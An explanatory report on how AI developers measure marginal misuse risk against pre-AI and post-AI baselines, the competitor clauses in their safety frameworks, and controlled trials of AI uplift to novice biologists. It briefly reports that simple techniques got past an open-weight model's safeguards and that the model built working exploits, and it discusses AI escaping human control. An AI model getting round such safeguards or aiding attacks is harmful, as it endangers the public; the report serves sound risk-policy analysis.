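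A trend baseline measures how much sooner attackers get an ability, so it counts the added risk only until they would have got it anyway. Suppose an ability adds 3 in 10,000 to the yearly risk for as long as attackers have it. If they get it seven months earlier than they otherwise would have, the added risk is seven-twelfths of that, or 1.75 in 10,000, in total. Measured against a world without AI, the same ability adds 3 in 10,000 every year.

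Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws, because both the model and the spending had changed since the 2025 baseline. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had reportedly checked already.

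When the baseline is the existing trend, a model exactly on the trend line has zero marginal risk, however steep the line is. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin objects that society's response should depend on what the model can do and where the trend is heading, not on how far the model beats the others. The trend baseline helps forecasters judge whether a model's capabilities are surprising, but it is a poor guide to how much protection anyone needs.

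### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which type of baseline they used.

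The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body of its own members' policies, shows that companies use different baselines. As of June 2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it assessed a model before adding safeguards. Microsoft's baseline included the open-weight models then available, and Meta's included other leading models. Amazon compared its models with "other publicly available research or existing tools", which may or may not include rival AI. Two companies could therefore accurately report very different marginal risks for equally dangerous models. Several companies also reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a rival had weaker ones.

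There is a good case for the post-AI baseline. Marginal risk is supposed to compare worlds that differ by only one system, and a developer deciding whether to release a model can't take back the models that others have released. A 2023 baseline attributes to the new model everything that has changed since, including changes unrelated to AI. The Frontier Model Forum adds the practical objections that fixed baselines could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that developers might not be able to keep to them without common industry standards. Its members have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but their interest doesn't weaken the argument about cause and effect.

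The two types also fit together arithmetically. If R0 is the risk before modern AI and R1, R2 and so on are the risks after each successive release, then

R10 − R0 = (R1 − R0) + (R2 − R1) + … + (R10 − R9).

The left side is the increase over a pre-AI baseline, and each bracket on the right is the increase from one release over a post-AI baseline. The brackets add up to the full increase on the left.

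### Ten small steps

Suppose a rule lets developers release any model that raises risk by no more than 10% over the models already available. If ten successive releases each raise risk by exactly 10%, all ten pass, and the total risk ends up at 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times its starting level.

If the risk starts at 10 in 10,000 per year and each of ten releases raises it by 10%, it more than doubles by the eighth release and ends at about 26 in 10,000. Each increase is larger than the last because it is 10% of a higher risk. The first release adds 1 in 10,000 and the tenth adds 2.4. If the 10% limit were measured from the original risk instead, the second release would exceed it, because it brings the risk to 21% above the starting level.

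The example assumes that each model is more dangerous than anything before it, that attackers can use it, and that defences stay the same. If defenders use the new models to repair software faster than attackers can break it, some steps will reduce the risk. Risk can therefore accumulate under a post-AI baseline, though it does not have to, and the test cannot detect when it does.

Measurement error makes this worse. An evaluation too coarse to detect a 10% difference would miss ten successive increases of that size. Raman and colleagues want developers to investigate further when they detect small gains, even gains far from intolerable, but this helps only if the tests are sensitive enough to detect them.

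The Frontier Model Forum calls the process "risk creep", and Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog in slowly heating water. Both describe something that could happen, without measuring whether it has. The Forum also points out that one irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

One company could take all ten steps by itself if the baseline includes its own systems. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues (2024) noted that it was unclear whether the baseline should include those systems or only those of competitors. They also suggested that a company might count the systems it expects its rivals to build. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

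### A baseline that moves every few months

Raman and colleagues accept that comparing a new model with others on the market can be useful, but they object to making this the only test, especially for open-weight models. A developer can remove a closed model from the baseline by withdrawing it or restricting access to it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Judging each open release against the previous one would therefore let the baseline rise but never fall, which they call "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

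How quickly the baseline rises depends partly on how soon open models match the best closed ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Its score matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier.

Other measurements give broadly similar figures. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives a lag of four to seven months for two earlier open models, down from six to ten months for models from most of 2025. Because AISI and Epoch AI used different tests on different models, the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again. The lag is shorter for general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives averages of about three months in October 2025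 and four months in May 2026, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives 93 days, calculated on 3 December. None of these figures measures the lag in biology, and AISI warns against extending its cyber results to other abilities.

Mythos Preview is an example of how such a lag affects marginal risk. Less than six months after Mythos Preview was announced, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's tests had similar results. GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

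If a closed model were exactly as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, its marginal risk over the best open model would have been large in April 2026 and close to zero in October, even if its developer had changed nothing. A company that found its model too dangerous to release could wait six months and then measure almost no marginal risk, even though the risk to everyone else had risen.

The delay has some value. AISI describes it as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models, and Fasano and colleagues report that organisations using Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. This value depends on how long attackers go without the ability, so an analyst who uses a post-AI baseline and looks only at the day of release will leave it out.

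### Who answers for the total

The drawback of the post-AI baseline is that nobody is responsible for the total risk. The LessWrong discussion *marginal risk is bs* shows how much of that risk can go unclaimed. It concerns AI that escapes human control, not misuse, but the same arithmetic applies. One suggestion was that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be at least a tenth of the total. A commenter disagreed and imagined three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone. The first to build one has a 10% chance of having made it safe enough.

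If all three developers continue, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.2%, and the chance of disaster is 90% of that, or about 89%. If one stops, the risk falls to about 86%. Each developer can therefore correctly say that its own marginal risk is about 3 percentage points. These three contributions add up to about 9 points, which leaves about 80 points of the risk unattributed to any developer.

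Counting each developer's contribution in order of entry restores the full sum, as in the equation above, but divides it unevenly. The first developer adds 72 points, the second 14 and the third 3, although all three are doing the same thing. A post-AI baseline therefore attributes less uplift to developers who enter later.

Some industries avoid this by also limiting total risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the British nuclear industry considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable. A series of 10% increases would eventually reach such a limit, even if each one looked harmless. AI developers mostly rely on thresholds for what a model can do, which don't include a likelihood of harm.

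Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that contribute to risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. They don't ask developers to abandon the post-AI baseline. Any company could start stating its baseline immediately, and reporting results against both baselines would take little more work where the pre-AI figure is still obtainable.

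The last recommendation is much harder to carry out. Somebody has to estimate the total, and no developer controls all of it. Once open-weight models account for some of the increase, withdrawing products can't fully reverse it, so part of the reduction would have to come from better defences.

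## Whether similar help from other models excuses a release

A company can also use a post-AI baseline to justify weakening its safeguards. Suppose company B has released a model that would help attackers, with weak safeguards. Company A has an equally capable model with strong safeguards, which cost money and sometimes block legitimate biologists. Anyone A turns away can go to B, which has already raised R0, so A could relax its safeguards and add almost nothing to the total risk.

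By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors. Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave much of a justification.

### The clauses of 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But it made an exception if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards) without equivalent protections, and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", as Williams and colleagues quote the policy. If it did, it would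 acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024. In 2023 it had reserved the exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and had promised to consult the government first.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, added a stricter clause. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones, but it must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove that it does. Fortune (2025) reported criticism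 of the clause when it appeared.

OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the baseline risk from other developers' models in its ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not attach the same conditions to these decisions.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic dropped its clause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, but it kept the reasoning. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards for future models, which it could lower if its rivals had weaker ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

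Anthropic's new policy is firmer on current protections against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, and it makes no exception for when competitors are careless. The policy loosens future measures, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, which is now only a recommendation to the industry.

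Anthropic can still argue that its own contribution to the risk is small. If it concludes that the industry's systems pose a high absolute risk, but goes ahead partly because of that argument, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

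Williams and Freund point out that invoking the old clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. That incentive remains, since a small marginal risk can still help justify a release. Requiring the board's approval makes the incentive harder to act on, but Anthropic still does most of the judging itself.

Some readers had read Anthropic's original policy as a binding promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

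OpenAI seems to have kept its clause. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company would revise the framework. Two weeks later, its *Path to Astra* used the framework to classify Astra, the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and still linked to the April 2025 version.

### What company A would have to know

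Williams and colleagues argue that, to justify relaxing its safeguards, developer A must show that developer B's model has crossed the capability threshold, that B's safeguards are weaker than A's, and that relaxing A's safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

Companies find it difficult to apply such a threshold even to their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still unsure whether the model needed them. A knows far less about B's model than about its own. B's published scores may come from different tests or exaggerate what the model can do, and B may keep some safeguards secret. If A overestimates B's model or underestimates B's safeguards, it will relax its own safeguards when it shouldn't, and commercial pressure makes both mistakes more likely.

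Much of this difficulty disappears if B's model is open-weight, because A can download it, run its own tests and see how easily the safeguards can be removed. Anthropic's staff did something similar with GLM-5.3, measuring its ability to build exploits and trying to get past its safeguards. So the companies' clauses are easiest to apply to open models, and outsiders can also catch a mistaken judgement most easily there.

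Even if A knows all this about B's model, it can't tell what will happen to the total risk. OpenAI has not specified how large an increase would be "meaningful", and Anthropic did not specify what counted as "small". A would also need to know which safeguards it could relax, and by how much, before the total risk rose by that amount. That depends on how attackers choose their tools.

### Attackers who do not switch

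Even if the two models are equally capable, Williams and colleagues argue, the total misuse risk stays the same only under three conditions:

1. **Awareness.** Attackers know that B's model would help them.
2. **Low switching costs.** They can move to B's model with little trouble.
3. **No complementarity.** Using both models gives them nothing that either would not give alone.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely.

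Suppose 100 people a year seek an AI model's help with an attack. Of these, 40 know about B's model and can use it, while the other 60 know only A's, which is more famous. Help from either model raises a person's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. As long as A's safeguards hold, the expected number of successful attacks is 40 × 1% + 60 × 0.1%, or 0.46 a year. If A relaxes them, all 100 people get help and the expected number more than doubles, to 1 a year, even though B was already offering the same help.

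Attackers can probably switch easily between two chatbots that anyone can open in a browser. Switching may be harder if the alternative is an open-weight model that needs expensive hardware and some skill to run, unless a hosting service runs it for them. This complicates the case for relying on open rivals, which A can assess more easily than closed ones but which attackers may find harder to use.

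These two conditions matter most for novices. A well-funded group with technical staff will probably find the best unguarded model, so A's safeguards may do little to stop it. A novice is more likely to try the best-known chatbot and give up if it refuses. The argument for relaxing safeguards is therefore weaker for models that mainly widen access to known weapons than for tools that only experts would use.

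A's safeguards can be valuable even against attackers who know every model on the market, because different models may be good at different parts of an attack. In a two-step attack, A's model might get an attacker through the first step 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, while B's model does the reverse. Either model alone would give the attacker a 9% chance of completing the attack, so an overall test would rate them as equal. Using each model for the step it does well would give an 81% chance. A would therefore make the attack nine times as likely to succeed if it relaxed its safeguards on the grounds that B's model is just as capable.

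### Two models, each sufficient

A's calculation is correct if every attacker knows both models, can use either and gains nothing from having both. But B can make the same calculation. The table gives an attacker's chance of success in an invented case.

| Models without effective safeguards | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| A and B | 40% |
| Only A | 40% |
| Only B | 40% |
| Neither | 1% |

Starting from the first row, neither A nor B changes the chance of catastrophe by restoring its safeguards alone. If both restore them, the chance falls from 40% to 1%. This is called overdetermination, which means that several causes are each enough for the outcome, so removing any one of them changes nothing. Each company can honestly report a marginal risk of zero, even though the two models together add 39 percentage points.

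Meta used a test with this weakness in its first *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025. As Williams and colleagues quote it, Meta set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model reached the critical threshold only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Neither A nor B meets that test, since an attacker who lost one could use the other.

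Taken literally, Meta's test is even narrower than a test of marginal risk. If A were the only such model in the world, it would raise the chance of success from 1% to 40%. That is a large marginal increase, but A would still fall short of the critical threshold because the scenario could occur without it. Meta may have applied the test more sensibly. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta put the definition into practice.

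They also describe how lighter safeguards at one company could spread to others. For a model below the critical threshold, Meta weighed the benefits when deciding how to release it, which could lead to lighter safeguards. Another company could then cite Meta's model as a reason to relax its own safeguards.

### The legal "but-for" test

Meta's definition resembles the usual legal test of causation, under which a defendant's conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works well for most accidents, but it fails in the textbook case of two fires that merge and destroy a house, when either would have destroyed it alone. Each person who started a fire can truthfully say that the house would have burned anyway, so under the test neither of them caused the loss.

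Williams and colleagues give the example of a person who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. No mine could have prevented the disease alone, because four of the five would have had to take precautions. Some courts would still hold every mine liable, because some legal systems set aside the but-for test when several parties contribute to a harm.

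They think AI companies could face liability on similar grounds, but do not offer a full legal analysis. A company would be especially exposed if it had recognised a danger, guarded against it and then removed the protection because of a competitor, since it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

The asbestos case fits an attacker who used both models, because every mine exposed the worker to asbestos. It fits less well if the attacker used only A's model, because B then contributed nothing to the attack. A's excuse is then that the attacker could have used another model, which is a worse excuse, if anything. A shopkeeper who knowingly sells a gun to a murderer is not innocent just because the shop next door would also have sold him one.

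### Parfit on acts that do harm together

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined the moral version of this problem in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One mistake is to think that an act can be wrong only because of its own effects. Parfit imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes the victim worse off than he would otherwise have been, but together they kill him. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none on its own.

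Without a limit, anyone could be added to the set. Parfit limits it to the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. In the table, that group is A and B. A third company whose model gives attackers no help does not belong to it.

Another of Parfit's cases is more favourable to company A. Someone has poisoned a victim, who will soon die in pain. A second person can save a stranger's life, but only by doing something that also kills the victim immediately and painlessly. The second person does it because the victim is already dying. Parfit thinks the second person acts rightly. The poisoner alone is responsible for the harm, because the second person would not have killed the victim if the victim had not been poisoned.

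A company (A) that relaxes its safeguards only because a rival (B) has already done so is in some ways like the second person. If B had been careful, A would have been too, so B alone makes up the smallest group. The comparison holds only if B acted first and A's decision does some real good, as saving a life does. A slightly larger market share would not qualify. OpenAI's clause fairly well ensures that the rival has acted first, because OpenAI has to confirm what the other developer has done. Anthropic's 2025 clause did not, because it also covered a rival "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. Two companies with that clause could each relax in anticipation of the other.

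### Krueger's objections

The AI researcher David Krueger rejects marginal risk as a standard for AI developers. He compares them with a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If its staff learned that another laboratory was equally careless, they would still have no excuse for continuing. Krueger says that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes an acceptable defence, but not for putting everyone's life at risk. He also thinks the standard works against cooperation, because developers should be agreeing that none of them will build systems with unacceptable risks. He objects more to the acceptance of marginal risk as a normal standard than to any individual developer's decision.

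The laboratory example is persuasive about responsibility, but the second laboratory would have no excuse under a marginal analysis either. Two independent risks of 1% a month combine to 1.99%, so the second laboratory adds almost as much danger as the first. The excuse applies only when one source of danger makes another redundant, as in the table.

Overdetermination also undermines Krueger's rough estimate that each of three to ten leading developers accounts for between a third and a tenth of the total risk. In the reader's example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone. The risk is 89.28% with all three and 86.4% with two, so one developer adds about 3% of the total rather than a third. The example concerns loss of control, but the same effect applies to misuse. Krueger accepted that the estimate had been too simple, and noted that it works better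 when the risks are smaller.

One developer's share of the risk depends on how likely each developer is to build such an AI. If each has a 1% chance instead of 80%, the risk is about 2.67% with three developers and 1.79% with two, so one developer accounts for a third of the total, as Krueger first suggested. The reader's correction is another reason to distrust the excuse, because a developer can most easily claim a negligible share of the risk when disaster is close to certain.

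### What one company controls

The best defence of marginal reasoning is that a company controls only its own contribution. Company A cannot withdraw Company B's model or repair its safeguards. If A's safeguards prevent nothing, the money spent on them and the legitimate research they block are pure losses. A would do more good by spending that money on defences that work whichever model an attacker uses.

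This defence is strongest for safeguards against theft. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, as Williams and colleagues quote it, allows weaker security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. If an equally capable model is free to download, a thief gains little by stealing DeepMind's.

Anthropic argues more broadly that if one developer paused to improve safety while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In July 2026, Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument may be right, but it concerns the benefits of continuing development and doesn't show that the added risk is small. A company that makes this argument should estimate the benefits and the added risk separately.

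A's decisions also influence other companies. If A relaxes its standards because of B, a third company can relax its own because of A, and Williams and colleagues warn that a single defector could set off a rapid series of such decisions. A's marginal risk includes any increase it provokes this way, on top of the risk that builds up slowly as many companies each add a little. Comparing the two models' test scores would not measure the increase A provokes.

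A's safeguards also determine whether B's model is worth fixing. In the table, if A keeps its safeguards and B later adds some, the attacker's chance of success falls from 40% to 1%. If A has relaxed its safeguards, B's improvement achieves nothing. Suppose B has a one in four chance of fixing its model before anyone attempts an attack. By keeping its own safeguards, A lowers the attacker's chance of success from 40% to 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 1%, or 30.25%. That is a reduction of almost 10 percentage points, even though A's safeguards appear to make no difference on the day A decides.

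That benefit disappears if B's model is open-weight, because nobody can recall the copies. The case for relaxing is then about as strong as it can be, provided that attackers can use B's model and that A's model adds nothing to it.

In every other case, getting from 40% to 1% requires both companies to act, so a company that relies on the marginal argument has good reason to want rules that bind its competitors too. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, though its subject was control over superintelligence, not misuse. Williams and Freund accept Anthropic's claim that this is a collective action problem, and argue that Anthropic should therefore be pressing for stronger regulation more actively than it has.

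## Measuring uplift in controlled trials

A company that calls its marginal risk small relies on an estimate of how much its model would help an attacker. The most direct evidence comes from controlled trials, in which researchers give AI to some people but not to others and compare what the two groups can do.

### How an uplift trial works

In the usual design, researchers recruit volunteers and randomly assign each one to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempt the same task, and graders score the results without knowing who had AI. Random assignment should give the groups about the same mix of talent, training and determination, so a large difference in scores is probably due to the AI. If volunteers chose their own group, the most motivated might all pick AI, and they would have scored higher even without it.

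Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so every trial uses a stand-in task. In some trials, participants write a plan, which experts grade. In others, they do harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that performance on a stand-in may not predict performance on the real task, and suggest first checking whether it predicts performance on similar safe tasks. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what any AI safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports. A trial of written plans measures how graders judge a document, which is not a direct measure of what its author could do.

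### Trials on paper

Two organisations published trials of this kind in January 2024. One of them, the research organisation RAND, had 15 teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with only the internet and some with a language model from the summer of 2023 as well. The experts who graded the plans found no significant difference in how viable they were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.64, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time.

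OpenAI's trial had 100 participants, half biologists with doctorates and half students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant, but with only about 25 people in each arm of each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest real effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the early controlled studies found limited evidence that general-purpose models helped much beyond the internet.

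In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, people with the model scored 2.53 times as high on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon as people with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that trials like this one contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter protections. The paper also notes that earlier uplift studies had extremely small samples, such as eight to ten people.

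The figure of 2.53 is a ratio of plan scores. It doesn't mean that an attacker with Claude would be 2.53 times as likely to succeed, because a plan can earn many more points and still contain a mistake that would make it fail. In an earlier Anthropic trial, even the best plan had such mistakes.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Written plans can't show whether a beginner could carry them out. The few earlier studies that tested novices in a laboratory had ten participants or fewer. In February 2026, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported a much larger trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of them work at Active Site, a research non-profit, and they ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

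Researchers recruited 153 people who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI plus the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models.

The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For the other group, the researchers blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, including AI answers in search engines. This prevented much of the contamination that makes a pre-AI baseline hard to arrange. In exit surveys, four of the 76 admitted using AI occasionally, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

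Participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials and methods to use. The three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and the production of a harmless virus, which together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants also did a warm-up task in handling small volumes of liquid and a final measurement task. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

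The researchers preregistered success at all three core tasks as the trial's main outcome. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) achieved it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid handling (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
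| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design. The preregistration and blind assessment protect well against anyone skewing the result.

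### What the interval rules out

Only nine people in the whole trial succeeded. The success rate was 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the control group, a ratio of 0.79. Taken at face value, this means AI made people about a fifth less likely to succeed, but two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

A confidence interval is a range of possible true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated a trial many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals they calculated would contain the true effect. In this trial, the interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's 6.6% is about right, the true success rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

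The trial gives good evidence against a fivefold increase in the success rate and fairly good evidence against a threefold one, but it doesn't rule out a doubling or a halving. "No significant difference" correctly describes this result, but a reader who shortens it to "no difference" loses most of what the trial found.

Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to replace the phrase with an equivalence test, in which they say in advance how large an uplift would matter and then check whether the data exclude it. Hong and colleagues' result would have counted as reassuring if they had chosen a fivefold uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, but inconclusive if they had chosen a doubling. The same data can therefore lead to different conclusions, depending on how much uplift someone is prepared to tolerate.

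The trial was less sensitive than its designers had intended. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and most of the experts and forecasters who predicted the result also expected a larger effect. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial therefore had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for at least 95%, because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm.

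Hong and colleagues also fitted one statistical model to all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They added this analysis afterwards, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered, but a modest benefit is probably still the best single guess.

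### Help that stopped short of success

AI seems to have helped most with cell culture. People with AI succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059), but was significant among the 128 who attended nearly every session (80% with AI, 63% without). One low p-value among several outcomes is weak evidence, though the earlier successes support it.

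The AI group also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues broke the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more of the AI group than of the control group completed the step. These 21 results are not independent, because the same people take the steps in sequence. Someone who gets started on a task adds to the count at every later step they reach. Still, the pattern suggests that AI helps beginners past the early obstacles, such as working out how to begin.

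Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded a picture to it, which might have helped when an experiment went wrong. But people who used the models more heavily, or sent more pictures, did no better at cell culture.

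### The advice was often wrong

The weak result had two popular explanations. One was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that Sandbrink thought Aum Shinrikyo had lacked, and that no chatbot can pass it on. The other was that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. The result should hold for years if the first explanation is right, but it may already be out of date if the second is.

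In November 2026, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published evidence for the second. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on a part of the cloning task where a language model ought to be useful, in which participants worked entirely on a computer to choose the right starting materials from a list.

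The original analysis had suggested that this part went well. Of the 60 people who requested materials, it counted 56 as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, which made hands-on skill look like the great obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several items, of which the right ones were only some. The notebooks showed what people had actually used in their last attempt:

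| What happened to the 77 people with AI | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials | 27 |
| Used the right materials with the wrong method | 4 |
| Chose correctly, then failed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

So only 29 people, not 56, could have succeeded at the bench. Twelve of them did, a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% using the earlier count. Nearly half of the 65 failures involved a wrong choice, and about a quarter happened after people had made every choice correctly.

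If good advice had led all 60 to the right materials and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the cloning task. That is 32%, compared with 16% in the actual AI group and 18% in the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at everything else. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly point out that nobody can know whether those who chose wrongly would have failed later anyway.

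They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. They expect future trials with newer models to find more uplift. This expectation is reasonable, but it rests on the quality of the advice. No one has yet repeated the laboratory trial with novices using a 2026 model to measure how much the better advice helps them.

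### How much of the barrier is tacit?

The reanalysis weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation but doesn't rule it out. Of the people who chose the right materials and method, 59% still failed. Wrong advice can explain why AI didn't help, but not why the task was so hard, because the internet group did about equally badly without AI.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object to treating tacit knowledge as one thing and rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Following a long procedure reliably, or recognising a common failure, takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only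 the basic skills.

Their evidence is that many people have those skills. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year, including schoolchildren, enter an international competition to engineer living systems. These figures show that laboratory skill is common, but nearly all of these people had teachers, so the figures don't show that a beginner can learn it alone with a chatbot. And if so many people already have the skills, novices may be the wrong people to study in these trials.

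The laboratory trial supports Jia and colleagues' argument better than their own examples do. Cell culture was supposed to be difficult because it depends on practice and a trained eye, yet 55% of the internet group managed it without a teacher, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. But the trial also counts against Jia and colleagues, because only about one person in 17 completed all three core tasks. An ordinary student can evidently learn one technique in eight weeks, but not carry out all the tasks in sequence.

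Working scientists seem to have a related experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. These researchers already have laboratory skills, so inexperience can't explain all of AI's limits there.

### Four times as accurate on a computer

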